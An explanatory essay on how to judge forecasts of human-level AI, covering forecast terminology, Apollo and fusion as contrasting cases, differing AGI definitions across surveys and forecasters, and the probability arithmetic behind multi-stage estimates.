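# Forecasts of Human-Level AI: What They Assume and How to Judge Them

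## What separates extrapolation from speculation

Forecasts of human-level AI estimate when machines will do intellectual work about as well as people do. They are as old as the field. In 1950 Alan Turing expected that by 2000 computers would pass his conversation test 30% of the time. As of early 2026, forecasts ranged from one to four years away, according to some heads of AI companies, to the middle of the century, according to the largest survey of researchers. A common complaint is that all such dates are speculation because they depend on techniques nobody has found, and that a respectable forecast would extrapolate from measurements. To judge this complaint, a reader needs to know some terms and how to tell extrapolation from speculation.

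### The vocabulary of a forecast

A timeline is a forecast of when an AI milestone will arrive, properly expressed as a spread of probabilities over years. Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 80% by 2080. The median date is 2040, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. The remaining 20%, which covers arrival after 2080 or never, is the tail. Quoting the median without the tail can badly misrepresent a forecaster. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a critic of present methods, said in 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade". Leaving out his remark that the distribution "has a long tail" makes him sound more bullish than he is.

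Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the outputs fit a body of examples or score well on set tasks, so nobody writes the resulting skills in by hand. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) puts the growth of training compute for leading models at four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Language models drafted this RAND report, and RAND researchers directed and checked the work.

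A scaling law is an observed regularity between inputs such as compute and a model's error. Usually the error E falls as a power of compute C, E = aC^(−b), so every doubling of compute removes the same fraction of the error. If b were 0.05, a doubling would remove about 3.4%. The error is usually measured on a narrow task, such as predicting the next word of a text. A benchmark is a fixed set of problems for comparing systems. MMLU, a well-known one, covers 57 academic subjects. GPT-3 scored about 43% on it in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, compared with roughly 90% for human experts.

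### Four questions to put to a date

Extrapolation projects a measured quantity forward, on the assumption that the process behind it continues, to a target in the same unit. Speculation is a forecast in which at least one necessary step rests on judgement, with no measured trend or worked-out method behind it. Four questions sort one from the other:

1. Has anyone measured the quantity?
2. Do people understand the process that drives it, and is that process still running?
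3. Is the target in the same unit as the measurement?
4. Is every step between here and the target a known one?

If training compute grows by a factor of g each year, for example, it reaches T times its present level after log T / log g years. A thousandfold increase takes about five years at fourfold annual growth and a little under four at sixfold. As a forecast of compute, this does well on all four questions, provided that companies keep buying chips and power at the same pace. Using the same calculation to forecast "a machine that can do a lawyer's job" requires a separate argument linking the amount of compute to the ability to do legal work.

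The second question is easy to overlook when a trend has run for decades. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, is the standard example. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, suggested imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the trend would have survived. They judged that Moore's law depended mainly on a market economy and the absence of a major catastrophe. A trend like this lasts as long as people keep funding it, and Gordon Moore himself thought this one had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since chip makers planned by it and feared falling behind.

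Armstrong and Sotala's distinction between "grind" and "insight" is useful for the fourth question. Grind is hard work and money, and people estimate it tolerably well. Publishers often release video games late, but seldom absurdly late, even though making a game involves a good deal of invention. Insight is a new idea, and nobody can reliably predict when one will come. If only grind remains, the route is a known series of steps that each work at some scale, and people can estimate how much more work and money those steps need. Anyone who bases a forecast on grind therefore has to show first that grind is enough, meaning that no missing technique still requires an insight.

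A speculative forecast can still be right, and even a neat extrapolation fails when the process behind it stops. Readers can use the questions to judge how far to rely on a forecast date.

### A known route: the Moon

The American Moon programme is the usual example of a bold date that was met, and its planning documents let us apply the four questions using only what was known beforehand. In NASA's *A Plan for Manned Lunar Landing* (1961), dated three months before President Kennedy set the goal, a working group under George Low concluded that "no invention or breakthrough is believed to be required". The group tabulated how much American rockets could push to escape velocity, naming a vehicle for each figure: 750 pounds in 1961, 2,500 by 1963, twice that in 1964, and more than three times the 1964 figure in 1967. It also gave the target in pounds. An 8,000-pound spacecraft could make the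 trip if six or seven of the 1967 rockets met in Earth orbit to assemble and fuel it, or if engineers built a much larger rocket, Nova.

There were serious unknowns. No American had been weightless for longer than a minute, and nobody knew how much radiation shielding a crew would need. But experiments to answer both questions were already scheduled, and there were fallbacks if the results were bad. The spacecraft could have artificial gravity if weightlessness proved harmful, and it could carry more weight if the crew needed more shielding. The group forecast a Moon landing between 1968 and 1971, and it took place in July 1969.

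NASA did not reach the Moon by the route in the February plan. Logsdon recounts in *Project Apollo* that the 1967 rocket never got beyond preliminary design and that NASA dropped Nova as too large a jump. NASA settled only in November 1962 on the method that worked, which was to leave the return craft orbiting the Moon while a small lander went down. The February plan had not included that option. The cost estimate was less accurate than the date. Low's group had put the programme at $7 billion, and by April 1961 NASA was quoting $33.7 billion, though that figure covered its whole ten-year plan at an accelerated pace. The date held because there were several workable ways to reach the Moon and the government was willing to pay for one of them. In 1959, without that promise of money, NASA's own plan had put a landing "beyond 1970".

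Even with a known route, a Moon landing did not look easy. *Enchanted Rendezvous* (Hansen, 1999) describes engineers at NASA's Langley centre who could not at first believe that Kennedy meant a landing in under nine years.

### A missing technique: fusion power

Fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the Sun, is a contrasting case. Opening a United Nations conference on atomic energy in 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that "a method will be found" for controlled fusion within two decades, as quoted in *Fusion history beyond the fiascos*. Time's *The Atomic Future* reported the stronger claim of useful electric power by 1975, and added that Bhabha thought this conservative. He reasoned that no known science ruled fusion out and that the first fission reactor was not yet fifteen years old. This argument relied on possibility and analogy rather than a measured trend,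 and the forecast depended on a discovery that had not yet been made.

There was no fusion power by 1975. It was 2022 before physicists at the US National Ignition Facility got more energy out of a fusion reaction than their lasers had delivered to the fuel, and that comparison leaves out the far larger amount of electricity the lasers drew. Shankland (2026), writing in *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* for a company that hopes to be next, still counted only one machine in the world with a net gain. Energy gain is at least a measured quantity, but a record gain in a laboratory doesn't measure what a power station's electricity would cost or whether the station could keep delivering it for years.

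An old joke says that fusion is always thirty years away. *How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) checked this against 45 publications from 1985 to 2022. Its fitted curve put fusion 19.3 years away thirty years before the review, 28.3 years away a decade later, 27.8 a decade after that, and 17.8 at the time of writing. Those waits imply arrival in roughly 2012, 2031, 2041 and 2041. The expected date moved later for two decades and then stayed the same for one, a better record than the joke suggests. But the evidence is weak, because the straight-line trend towards shorter waits is not statistically significant and about a dozen of the 45 entries are versions of the joke itself, entered as if they were estimates. Takeda also works for a fusion start-up, as Gizmodo's *Why Is Fusion Energy Always 10 Years Away?* notes.

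Fusion companies are again setting dates for commercial power. Gibney (2026), in *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid*, reported that several promise commercial plants by the early 2030s, after almost $10 billion of private investment in a decade. Some researchers warn that large engineering problems remain. One of the companies, Helion, had planned to supply Microsoft by 2028, but Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, found it hedging in September.

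Defenders of fusion fairly reply that progress depends on funding, which was often poor. Apollo's date certainly depended on money, but funding determines a date only once the remaining work needs only sustained effort, and for most of fusion's history it was unclear whether that was true. A plasma physicist with sixty years' experience also points out, in Physics Today's *Fusion power's future*, that engineers used to tell the same thirty-years joke about electric rocket propulsion, which hundreds of spacecraft now use. A technology can fail the fourth question for a generation and then pass it, and the jokes don't help predict when.

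### The two positions on AI

Any argument about AI has to start from what it can already do, and that has changed quickly. As of December 2026, the leading systems are agents that use software tools to pursue a goal unsupervised, alone or in large teams. They often complete programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Many benchmarks that were hard in 2025 are now nearly solved. In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, a quarter of the experts gave AI only a 30% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar reward, by 2040. OpenAI published a solution to one of them, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. Live Science reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026) that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of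 the seven, followed in November, also produced with AI. Computers can check answers in software and mathematics, but ability is harder to measure in most other work.

Even people who think human-level AI is possible can object to predicting its date. Armstrong and Sotala, who worked at institutes devoted to preparing for it, gave this objection much of its force. They wrote that AI forecasts concern a machine that "no-one knows how to build". If building it takes an insight, predicting the date is harder than predicting when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis is stated exactly and lacks only a proof, whereas nobody can say what the missing idea about intelligence is. Extrapolating the growth of computing power does not solve this problem by itself. Armstrong and Sotala describe "Moore's law hence AI" forecasts, which set the date at the moment computers match some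 property of the brain. Such an argument is valid only if the forecaster has shown that no new insight is necessary, and they found that forecasters often skipped this step. The physicist David Deutsch, whom they cite, holds that AI needs a fundamentally new understanding of what knowledge is.

LeCun's present-day version of the argument is that language models lack abilities, such as planning, that more training of the same kind will not supply. The strongest form of the argument is that present systems may also be unable to invent their own replacement. If so, the date of human-level AI depends on when a person happens to have the missing idea, which no amount of spending can buy, and a forecaster who names a year is guessing.

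The logic here is sound, but it assumes that nobody knows how to build human-level AI, which may not stay true. Hardly anyone would have disputed that assumption in 2012. A World Economic Forum article (2018) still stated that "we have no idea how to build AGI" (AI of roughly human generality) and that no approach had proved much better than the rest. Since then, large language models have put one approach well ahead. Even Armstrong and Sotala allowed an exception, because they thought there was a convincing case that scanning a human brain and simulating it would take only grind.

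The opposing view holds that the route to human-level AI is known because the field is already on it. Training can find parameters that work without a theory of intelligence, and people can study them afterwards. Scaling laws have held over several orders of magnitude, and nobody has given a principled reason why they should fail at any particular size. The same basic method has produced competence in coding, medicine and mathematics without a separate discovery for each. On this account, the field needs only more compute, better data and the kind of modest improvements engineers have been making all along. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, adds that systems that are good at coding and research help to build their successors, which speeds up the work. Sam Altman of OpenAI has put the claim more bluntly, saying, according to Clearer Thinking, that his company "knows how to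 build AGI".

Both men have a product to sell. Their industry spends more than $300 billion a year on infrastructure, which suggests that the belief is sincere, but the firms that spend the most also predict the boldest dates, so the spending does not independently confirm their forecasts. Sarma and colleagues graded the signals for robustness, meaning their consistency and independence, and rated compute trends high, the continuation of scaling laws medium and specific predicted years low.

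The two camps agree more than their rhetoric suggests. Both accept that people have measured compute, error and benchmark scores, and both expect the scores to keep rising. They disagree on the third question, whether those measures can stand in for human intellectual work, and on the fourth. If Amodei and Altman are right, AI is about where Low's working group was in February 1961, with a plan that still needs revision and funding. If LeCun is right, it is closer to where Bhabha was in 1955. Sarma and colleagues think the most telling evidence will come from models that cost $10 billion or more to train, particularly from whether they can handle tasks unlike any they trained on.

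## Fix what event is being forecast

A date for human-level AI can be right or wrong only if people can agree on whether the event has happened. In January 2026, people disagreed about whether it already had. OpenAI defines AGI (artificial general intelligence) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The policy writer Dean Ball argued that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model already on sale, more or less met that definition. Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence and called for clearer milestones.

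In a 2016 study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser took a common phrase, a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, and replaced the vague words with numbers to make it clearer. The machine must handle 95% of the occupations on the US government's list, match the median paid worker in each, need no more than six months of training, and cost no more than 10,000 times as much as that worker. The cost limit is very generous, since a machine replacing someone paid $30 an hour could cost $300,000 an hour and still count.

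Changing the thresholds in a definition of human-level AI changes the event being forecast. For a forecast about jobs, Muehlhauser suggested asking when machines could do 70% of occupations for what a human worker costs. For a forecast about losing control of AI, he suggested asking when they could match a 90th-percentile worker, at any cost, in a few occupations such as AI research and computer security. Machines are better at some occupations than others, so by the time one reaches human level in the last occupation on a list, it will probably be far better than people at most of the rest. The date when AI can do everything on the list therefore depends on the hardest occupation, and may fall long after AI has changed most work.

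### What the best-known forecasts are about

The most quoted dates come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers conducted in 2023. Grace and colleagues asked when two targets would be reached. High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour is reached when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both targets include physical work such as plumbing and surgery, so they require robots as well as low cost. Neither requires anyone to use the machines. Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about "feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

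The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others, including superforecasters, who have strong records in short-range forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's definition of AGI. The system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and running it must cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour. It must be commercially available, but the definition doesn't require robots or adoption by companies. A footnote to the same article describes the target inconsistently as beating "top human performance", which is a higher standard than outperforming a 90th-percentile professional.

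Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, has a weak and a strong version of AGI. For the weak one, according to *How would we evaluate if an AI is an AGI?*, a single system has to pass four tests:

- a Turing test, in which it convinces judges in conversation that it is human
- a multiple-choice test that depends on everyday knowledge
- the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, at the 75th percentile
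- the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, all 24 rooms of it, after less than 100 hours of play

The weak version has no requirements for cost, use or robotics. Its tests are exact but a little arbitrary, since a system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and still not count if nobody had set it to learn the game. The strong version is harder and requires robotics, because the rules quoted by Andy Matuschak include assembling a physical model. It can resolve on a demonstration, a credible statement by the developers, or a vote by a three-person committee.

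In late October 2025, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) showed a median of October 2027 for the weak version. The median for the strong version was June 2033, with the middle half of the probability between October 2028 and June 2045. Earlier that month, the strong version's own page, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), had shown a median of October 2033. By mid-March 2026, a copy of that page kept by the Longterm Wiki showed September 2032. The choice of version therefore changed the date by more than five years, compared with a change of about one year from five months of news.

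Automated Coder is a much narrower target. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines it as an AI for which the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The definition doesn't require robots or set a price limit, and leaves the company to judge what is worth paying for. The company must be using AI to have this preference, but it need not dismiss anybody. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030, all assuming that developers go as fast as they technically can. Lifland's 10th to 90th percentile range was June 2027 to October 2070.

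A reader of the group's earlier *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) asked how anyone would know that Automated Coder had arrived, since no company ever has to make that choice. The reader also asked about AI that makes development ten or a hundred times faster but lacks one ability, so the company still needs its engineers. The August update partly answers these questions with a measurable substitute, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimates this factor at about 20 for Automated Coder and about 2 for current AI.

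Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, put the chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 at 50% in an interview reported in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. Legg defines both minimal and full AGI by ability alone. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, while full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including new scientific theories and symphonies. Legg also proposes a two-stage test. The system must first pass a broad set of typical human tasks. Teams of people with full access to its workings must then spend months looking for a weak point and fail to find one.

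The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, complains that beating an ordinary person is too low a bar. Marcus had offered Elon Musk a bet on AGI with five criteria, two of which ordinary untrained people could not meet, and says people in the field considered those criteria reasonable at the time. This dispute is about what "AGI" means, so Marcus could accept every one of Legg's probabilities and still deny that AGI was near.

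Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, defines AGI more strictly than Legg. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. In October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, which Kanchwala (2026) translates as roughly 2028 or 2029 in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Hassabis has also proposed testing for AGI by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said in February, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*.

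The Einstein test doesn't require robots or depend on a system's price or use, but almost no human could pass it. A system that failed might still do nearly every office job. It might also fail because far less text survives from before 1911 than today's models train on. Passing would be strong evidence of unusual ability in physics, but Hassabis's own definition also requires consistency. In an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he wanted robust behaviour "across the board for all cognitive tasks".

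Legg and Hassabis both talk about the next two or three years, but they are forecasting different events. Hassabis's target corresponds to Legg's full AGI, which Legg expected three to six years after minimal AGI when The Decoder reported his views. If minimal AGI came in 2028, full AGI would then follow between 2031 and 2034, later than Hassabis expects.

| Target | Robots? | Low cost? | Actual use? | Forecast |
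|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI | Yes | Yes, cheaper than people | No | 50% by 2047 (made in 2023) |
| Full automation of labour | Yes | Yes, cheaper than people | No | 50% by 2116 (made in 2023) |
| LEAP's AGI | No | Up to five times human cost | On sale, not necessarily adopted | 80% before 2100 (spring 2026) |
| Metaculus, weak | No | No | No | Median October 2027 (October 2025) |
| Metaculus, strong | Yes, to assemble a model | No | No | Median September 2032 (March 2026) |
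| Automated Coder | No | Only as the company judges | In use at the leading company | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 (August 2026) |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | No | No | No | 50% by 2028 |
| Full range of human cognition (Hassabis) | No | No | No | Two to three years (October 2026) |

Another approach is to score ability instead of setting a threshold. *A Definition of AGI* takes a well-educated adult as the standard and adapts human psychological tests in ten areas, such as reasoning and memory. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. A score shows partial progress, but an average can hide a severe weakness, such as current systems' very poor results on storing long-term memories.

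### Why two similar events came out 69 years apart

The researchers' combined forecast reached 50% in 2047 for HLMI but not until 2116 for full automation of labour, even though the two look like nearly the same event. An occupation consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. Full automation should therefore come no later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than sixty years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the discrepancy is not limited to one sample.

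They say they do not know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some people may have pictured physical work when they thought about occupations but not when they thought about tasks. Others may have imagined employers replacing their staff, although they were told to consider only feasibility. Those asked about labour had first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated.

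That last difference probably matters a good deal. The date for all occupations depends on the last one to be automated, and these respondents had just been thinking about which occupations would hold out longest. The 10% dates fit this explanation, because they are only ten years apart, at 2027 and 2037. Respondents gave early arrival some chance under both wordings, and the forecasts differ mainly in how long the last jobs might take to automate. The occupations respondents named most often were in computing and mathematics (91 answers) and the sciences (77), which are close to their own line of work.

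The public shows a similar pattern. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey published by Anthropic, found that 39% of American adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, but only 5% of American workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own job by then. Among Anthropic's staff, 91% expected AI to be capable of such a discovery, and a little over half expected it to be able to do that much of their job. These answers are consistent, since an AI could make a great discovery without being able to do most of a cook's job. Still, people seem to see more obstacles in work they know firsthand, and it is hard to tell whether this is because they understand the work well or because they are attached to it.

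The form of the question also affects the forecast. Grace and colleagues asked half their respondents how likely HLMI was by given years, and the other half by what year it would have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance. The first group's median was 34 years away and the second's was 17. Nobody knows which form is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get the published forecast of 2047.

Forecasts from a single group can also vary widely with the wording of the question. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave 2060 as the median date for "advanced AI", defined as passing a two-hour Turing test, two tests of knowledge and programming, and the game *Montezuma's Revenge*. They gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists by 2050, and a 74.8% chance by 2100. A straight line between those figures gives about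 42% by 2070. Rose Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a follow-up survey in which superforecasters gave only a 13% chance by 2070 to AI that could cheaply replace all human labour or transform the economy as deeply. They gave a 3.8% chance to a year in which the world economy grew by more than 15%.

Some of that spread is reasonable, because replacing all labour is harder than passing four tests. The follow-up also drew more respondents and offered no reward for accuracy. But some of the answers are inconsistent. The superforecasters' median for the same economic boom was lower for 2100 (3%) than for 2070, although anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100.

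A writer can make AI researchers sound bold by quoting 2047 or cautious by quoting 2116, and both figures are genuine. Until someone explains the gap, a fair account includes both dates and their definitions.

### Reading LEAP's numbers correctly

Readers can misunderstand a forecast's date even when the event is well defined. Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, LEAP's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts gave it a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The Forecasting Research Institute summarised this as a median forecast of 2050. A hurried reader would overlook the assumption and conclude that experts think AGI is as likely as not by 2050.

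They don't, because those three dates leave out the 20% chance that AGI fails to arrive this century. To include it, multiply:

chance by year t = (chance before 2100) × (chance by year t, if it comes before 2100)

This gives 0.8 × 0.25 = 20% by 2039, 0.8 × 0.5 = 40% by 2050 and 0.8 × 0.75 = 60% by 2065. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5 / 0.8 = 62.5%, halfway between the median and the third quartile. Linear interpolation between 2050 and 2065 puts that in 2057. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, so their overall chance by 2047 is about 40%.

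Multiplying the two medians gives an approximate result, because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on the other. Suppose three panellists give AGI a 100%, 80% and 30% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does, a 20%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' overall chances of AGI by 2050 are 20%, 40% and 27%, so the median is 27%. The shortcut is exact when the panellists rank in the same order on both questions, so that those who think AGI more likely also expect it sooner. That is plausible, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

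LEAP's panellists were also forecasting a vote, because the event occurs only if more than half the panel agrees that AGI, as defined, exists. A vote, like Nick Bostrom's verdict, gives a disputed question a definite answer. But the panel could take years to recognise a system that met the definition, or could agree too early that one exists.

Any difference that remains once the events match is real disagreement. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026 they gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. LEAP's target requires less skill, yet its experts gave it about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039. The price limit, the vote and the half-year between the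 forecasts could explain some of the difference, but it is hard to believe that they explain most of it.

### What a checkable forecast must state

Someone who wants to be able to say later whether a forecast came true needs to find these points in it:

1. **The work.** Which tasks or occupations count, and what share of them the machine must manage.
2. **The human standard.** A typical adult, the median worker, the 90th percentile or the best in the world, and as of which year.
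3. **Physical work.** Whether the target includes anything that needs a robot.
4. **Cost and training.** The highest price that still counts, and how long the machine may take to learn the job.
5. **The stage.** Whether a laboratory demonstration is enough, or the system must be on sale or in wide use.
6. **The judge.** Who decides that the event has happened, and on what evidence.
7. **The conditions.** Anything the forecaster takes for granted, such as no deliberate slowdown.
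8. **The probabilities.** The chance by each of several exact dates, the chance that the event never happens, and the day the forecaster made the estimate. "By 2028" and "before 2028" can differ by a year, which is a lot when the forecast is only two years long.

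## List what the forecast assumes

Most timelines give a year and a few reasons but don't state the premises behind the year. One way to find them is to suppose that the year has passed without human-level AI and ask what went wrong. Each plausible answer identifies something the forecaster assumed. In nearly all the answers, one of four premises turns out to be false.

| Premise | What people have measured | What rests on judgement |
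|---|---|---|
| Intelligence can run on a machine | Machines already do a good deal of skilled intellectual work | Nothing in the remaining work requires a brain |
| Money, chips, power and data keep growing | Past growth in spending and compute | Investors and suppliers will keep it up until the date |
| Methods turn those inputs into the missing abilities | Test scores have risen as inputs grew | Known methods will supply the rest, or someone will find new ones in time |
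| Nothing stops the work | How often wars, pandemics and depressions happen | How long one would delay AI, and whether anyone will slow it down on purpose |

Forecasters rarely argue about whether intelligence can run on a machine. Brains are physical systems, so a detailed enough simulation of one should work even if every other approach fails. This argument supports the possibility of human-level AI but doesn't help predict when it will arrive. Anyone who doubts the argument has reason to put more probability on "never".

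Past growth in the inputs is well measured, but forecasts have to assume how much will be invested over the next decade. They also have to assume that the inputs will grow together, since chips are useless without electricity. Data is an easily overlooked input. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the Automated Coder forecasts, acknowledged in August 2026 that the group's model assumes data will improve in step with methods. Lifland guessed that modelling data separately would make the timelines a bit longer.

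The premise about methods is where Amodei and LeCun disagree. Supporting it requires either evidence that known methods are enough or a reason to expect new ones by the forecast date.

History provides base rates for wars and depressions, but gives much less help with a deliberate slowdown.

### Ten steps to 0.4%

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) gives the most explicit list of premises. Ari Allyn-Feuer, who worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders, an engineer at OpenAI, wrote it for an Open Philanthropy essay contest. They thought the usual dates were too early. Their target is AI that people can train quickly and cheaply for almost any valuable task, including physical work, and that costs no more than a human worker. They divided the route into ten steps and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier steps had succeeded.

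| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Researchers find methods that can learn nearly any human task | 60% | 60% |
| 2. Machines learn those tasks faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| 3. An hour of human-level work by machine costs under $25 | 16% | 3.8% |
| 4. Good robots become cheap and plentiful | 60% | 2.3% |
| 5. Output of chips and electricity grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
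| 6. Regulation does not delay the target past 2043 | 70% | 0.74% |
| 7. Warnings from AI itself do not | 90% | 0.67% |
| 8. War does not | 70% | 0.47% |
| 9. Pandemics do not | 90% | 0.42% |
| 10. Depressions do not | 95% | 0.40% |

The result is one chance in 250. The last five figures are easy to misread. The 70% for war, for example, is the chance that no war delays the target beyond 2043. This is higher than the chance of peace, because a war might not cause such a delay. For depressions, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from a rate of about 0.5% a year, or 10% over twenty years, and supposed that half of them would do enough damage to delay the target. No other step is as close to a plain base rate. The cost estimate combines past trends in hardware with a very uncertain figure for how much computation a brain does. Most of the other numbers are judgements.

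Changing one step's probability from p to q multiplies the result by q/p, so raising the lowest probabilities can increase the result most. Suppose a reader is more hopeful about the first three steps. Raising the methods step from 60% to 90% lifts the result from 0.40% to 0.60%. Also raising the learning step from 40% to 80% doubles that to 1.2%, and raising the cost step from 16% to 60% brings it to 4.5%, about eleven times the original result. Even if all three steps were certain, the other seven would limit the result to 10.4%.

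Even setting all five steps for avoiding disasters and slowdowns to 100% gives a forecast of only 1.1%, because the technical and industrial steps together already make the probability small.

The definition matters more. Without the steps for cost, robots and mass production, the remaining probabilities, for methods, learning and avoiding the five possible delays, multiply to 9%. This is only a rough guide to what the two forecasters might say about an easier target, such as Shane Legg's minimal AGI, because they chose their delay figures with the harder target in mind. But in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the paper, Sanders said that a looser definition, such as AI as smart as people, would have had a higher probability.

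### Does a long list force a small answer?

The paper drew a standard objection, that a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look improbable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued this in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. His main example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages that Trump would have to survive, and six stages at 50% each multiply to about 1.6%.

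Trump's nomination doesn't by itself prove that Silver's estimate was unreasonable. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* criticizes the odds he gave for the later stages. On Silver's numbers, Trump would still have had only a 25% chance after surviving four of the stages. But a candidate who has survived four is probably stronger than Silver supposed, and deserves better odds in the last two. This criticism can hold even if Silver was right to start with a low number.

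The correct rule for two steps, A and B, is:

chance of both = (chance of A) × (chance of B, if A has happened)

If A and B each have a 50% chance, the chance of both is 25% if they are unrelated, but 50% if B always accompanies A. One forum commenter pointed out that cheap AI and a huge expansion of chip production tend to go together, so multiplying their probabilities as if they were unrelated gives too low an answer. Sanders agreed that they are strongly related but replied that the paper had already allowed for this. The 46% for chips and power assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, and would otherwise have been much lower.

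That is a good answer if the forecasters really did imagine the changed world at each step, which is hard to do. They may not have done so for war. They based their 30% chance of a war causing enough delay largely on the danger to Taiwan, where one company makes most advanced AI chips. A commenter objected that this step already assumes an enormous expansion of chip production, so Taiwan should matter less. Sanders called this a great criticism and said the war figure might reflect today's pattern of production too closely. Raising the chance of avoiding such a delay from 70% to 90% would only move the result from 0.40% to 0.51%, but the same mistake could affect several steps.

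Even if every conditional probability is correct, the forecast can still be wrong if some of its steps aren't necessary. A commenter addressed in the thread as Paul illustrated this with five random quantities, each as likely to be above its average as below. The chance that all five are above average is 1/2^5, or about 3%, but the chance that their total is above average is 50%, because a high value in one can make up for a low value in another. AI inputs may behave more like the total. Better methods reduce the computing power needed, and more computing power can make up for clumsy methods, so it's hard to say which methods are "good enough" without specifying the amount of computing power.

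Robots could work the same way, since a very capable AI might manage with poor ones. Sanders doubted this because plenty of people would operate robots remotely for very low pay, yet hardly anyone employs them to do so, which suggests that the hardware is the obstacle.

Another commenter recalculated the paper's estimate, assuming that lucky events could put a late project back on schedule, just as unlucky ones could delay a project that was on schedule. The commenter's three examples were an international race, scientific breakthroughs from an AI too expensive for ordinary work, and an economic boom that increased funding for the field. If each has a 5% chance and they are unrelated, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. The commenter's total was 14.2%, more than thirty times the paper's estimate. If each had a 1% chance, the total would be about 3%.

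Sanders made the most important concession in the exchange by accepting that the paper had given these scenarios no explicit probability, that including them was very reasonable, and that doing so gives much higher numbers. This doesn't establish the 14% figure, because the commenter chose 5% for illustration and assumed that any one of the events would be enough. By the paper's own figures, most failed projects would miss 2043 by decades, a gap that a boom might not close.

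*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* explains that lists of alternative routes have their own version of Yudkowsky's problem. Ten unrelated routes with a 5% chance each would give a 40% chance that at least one works, and an enthusiast can always raise the total by adding another. The true chance is lower if several routes depend on the same conditions.

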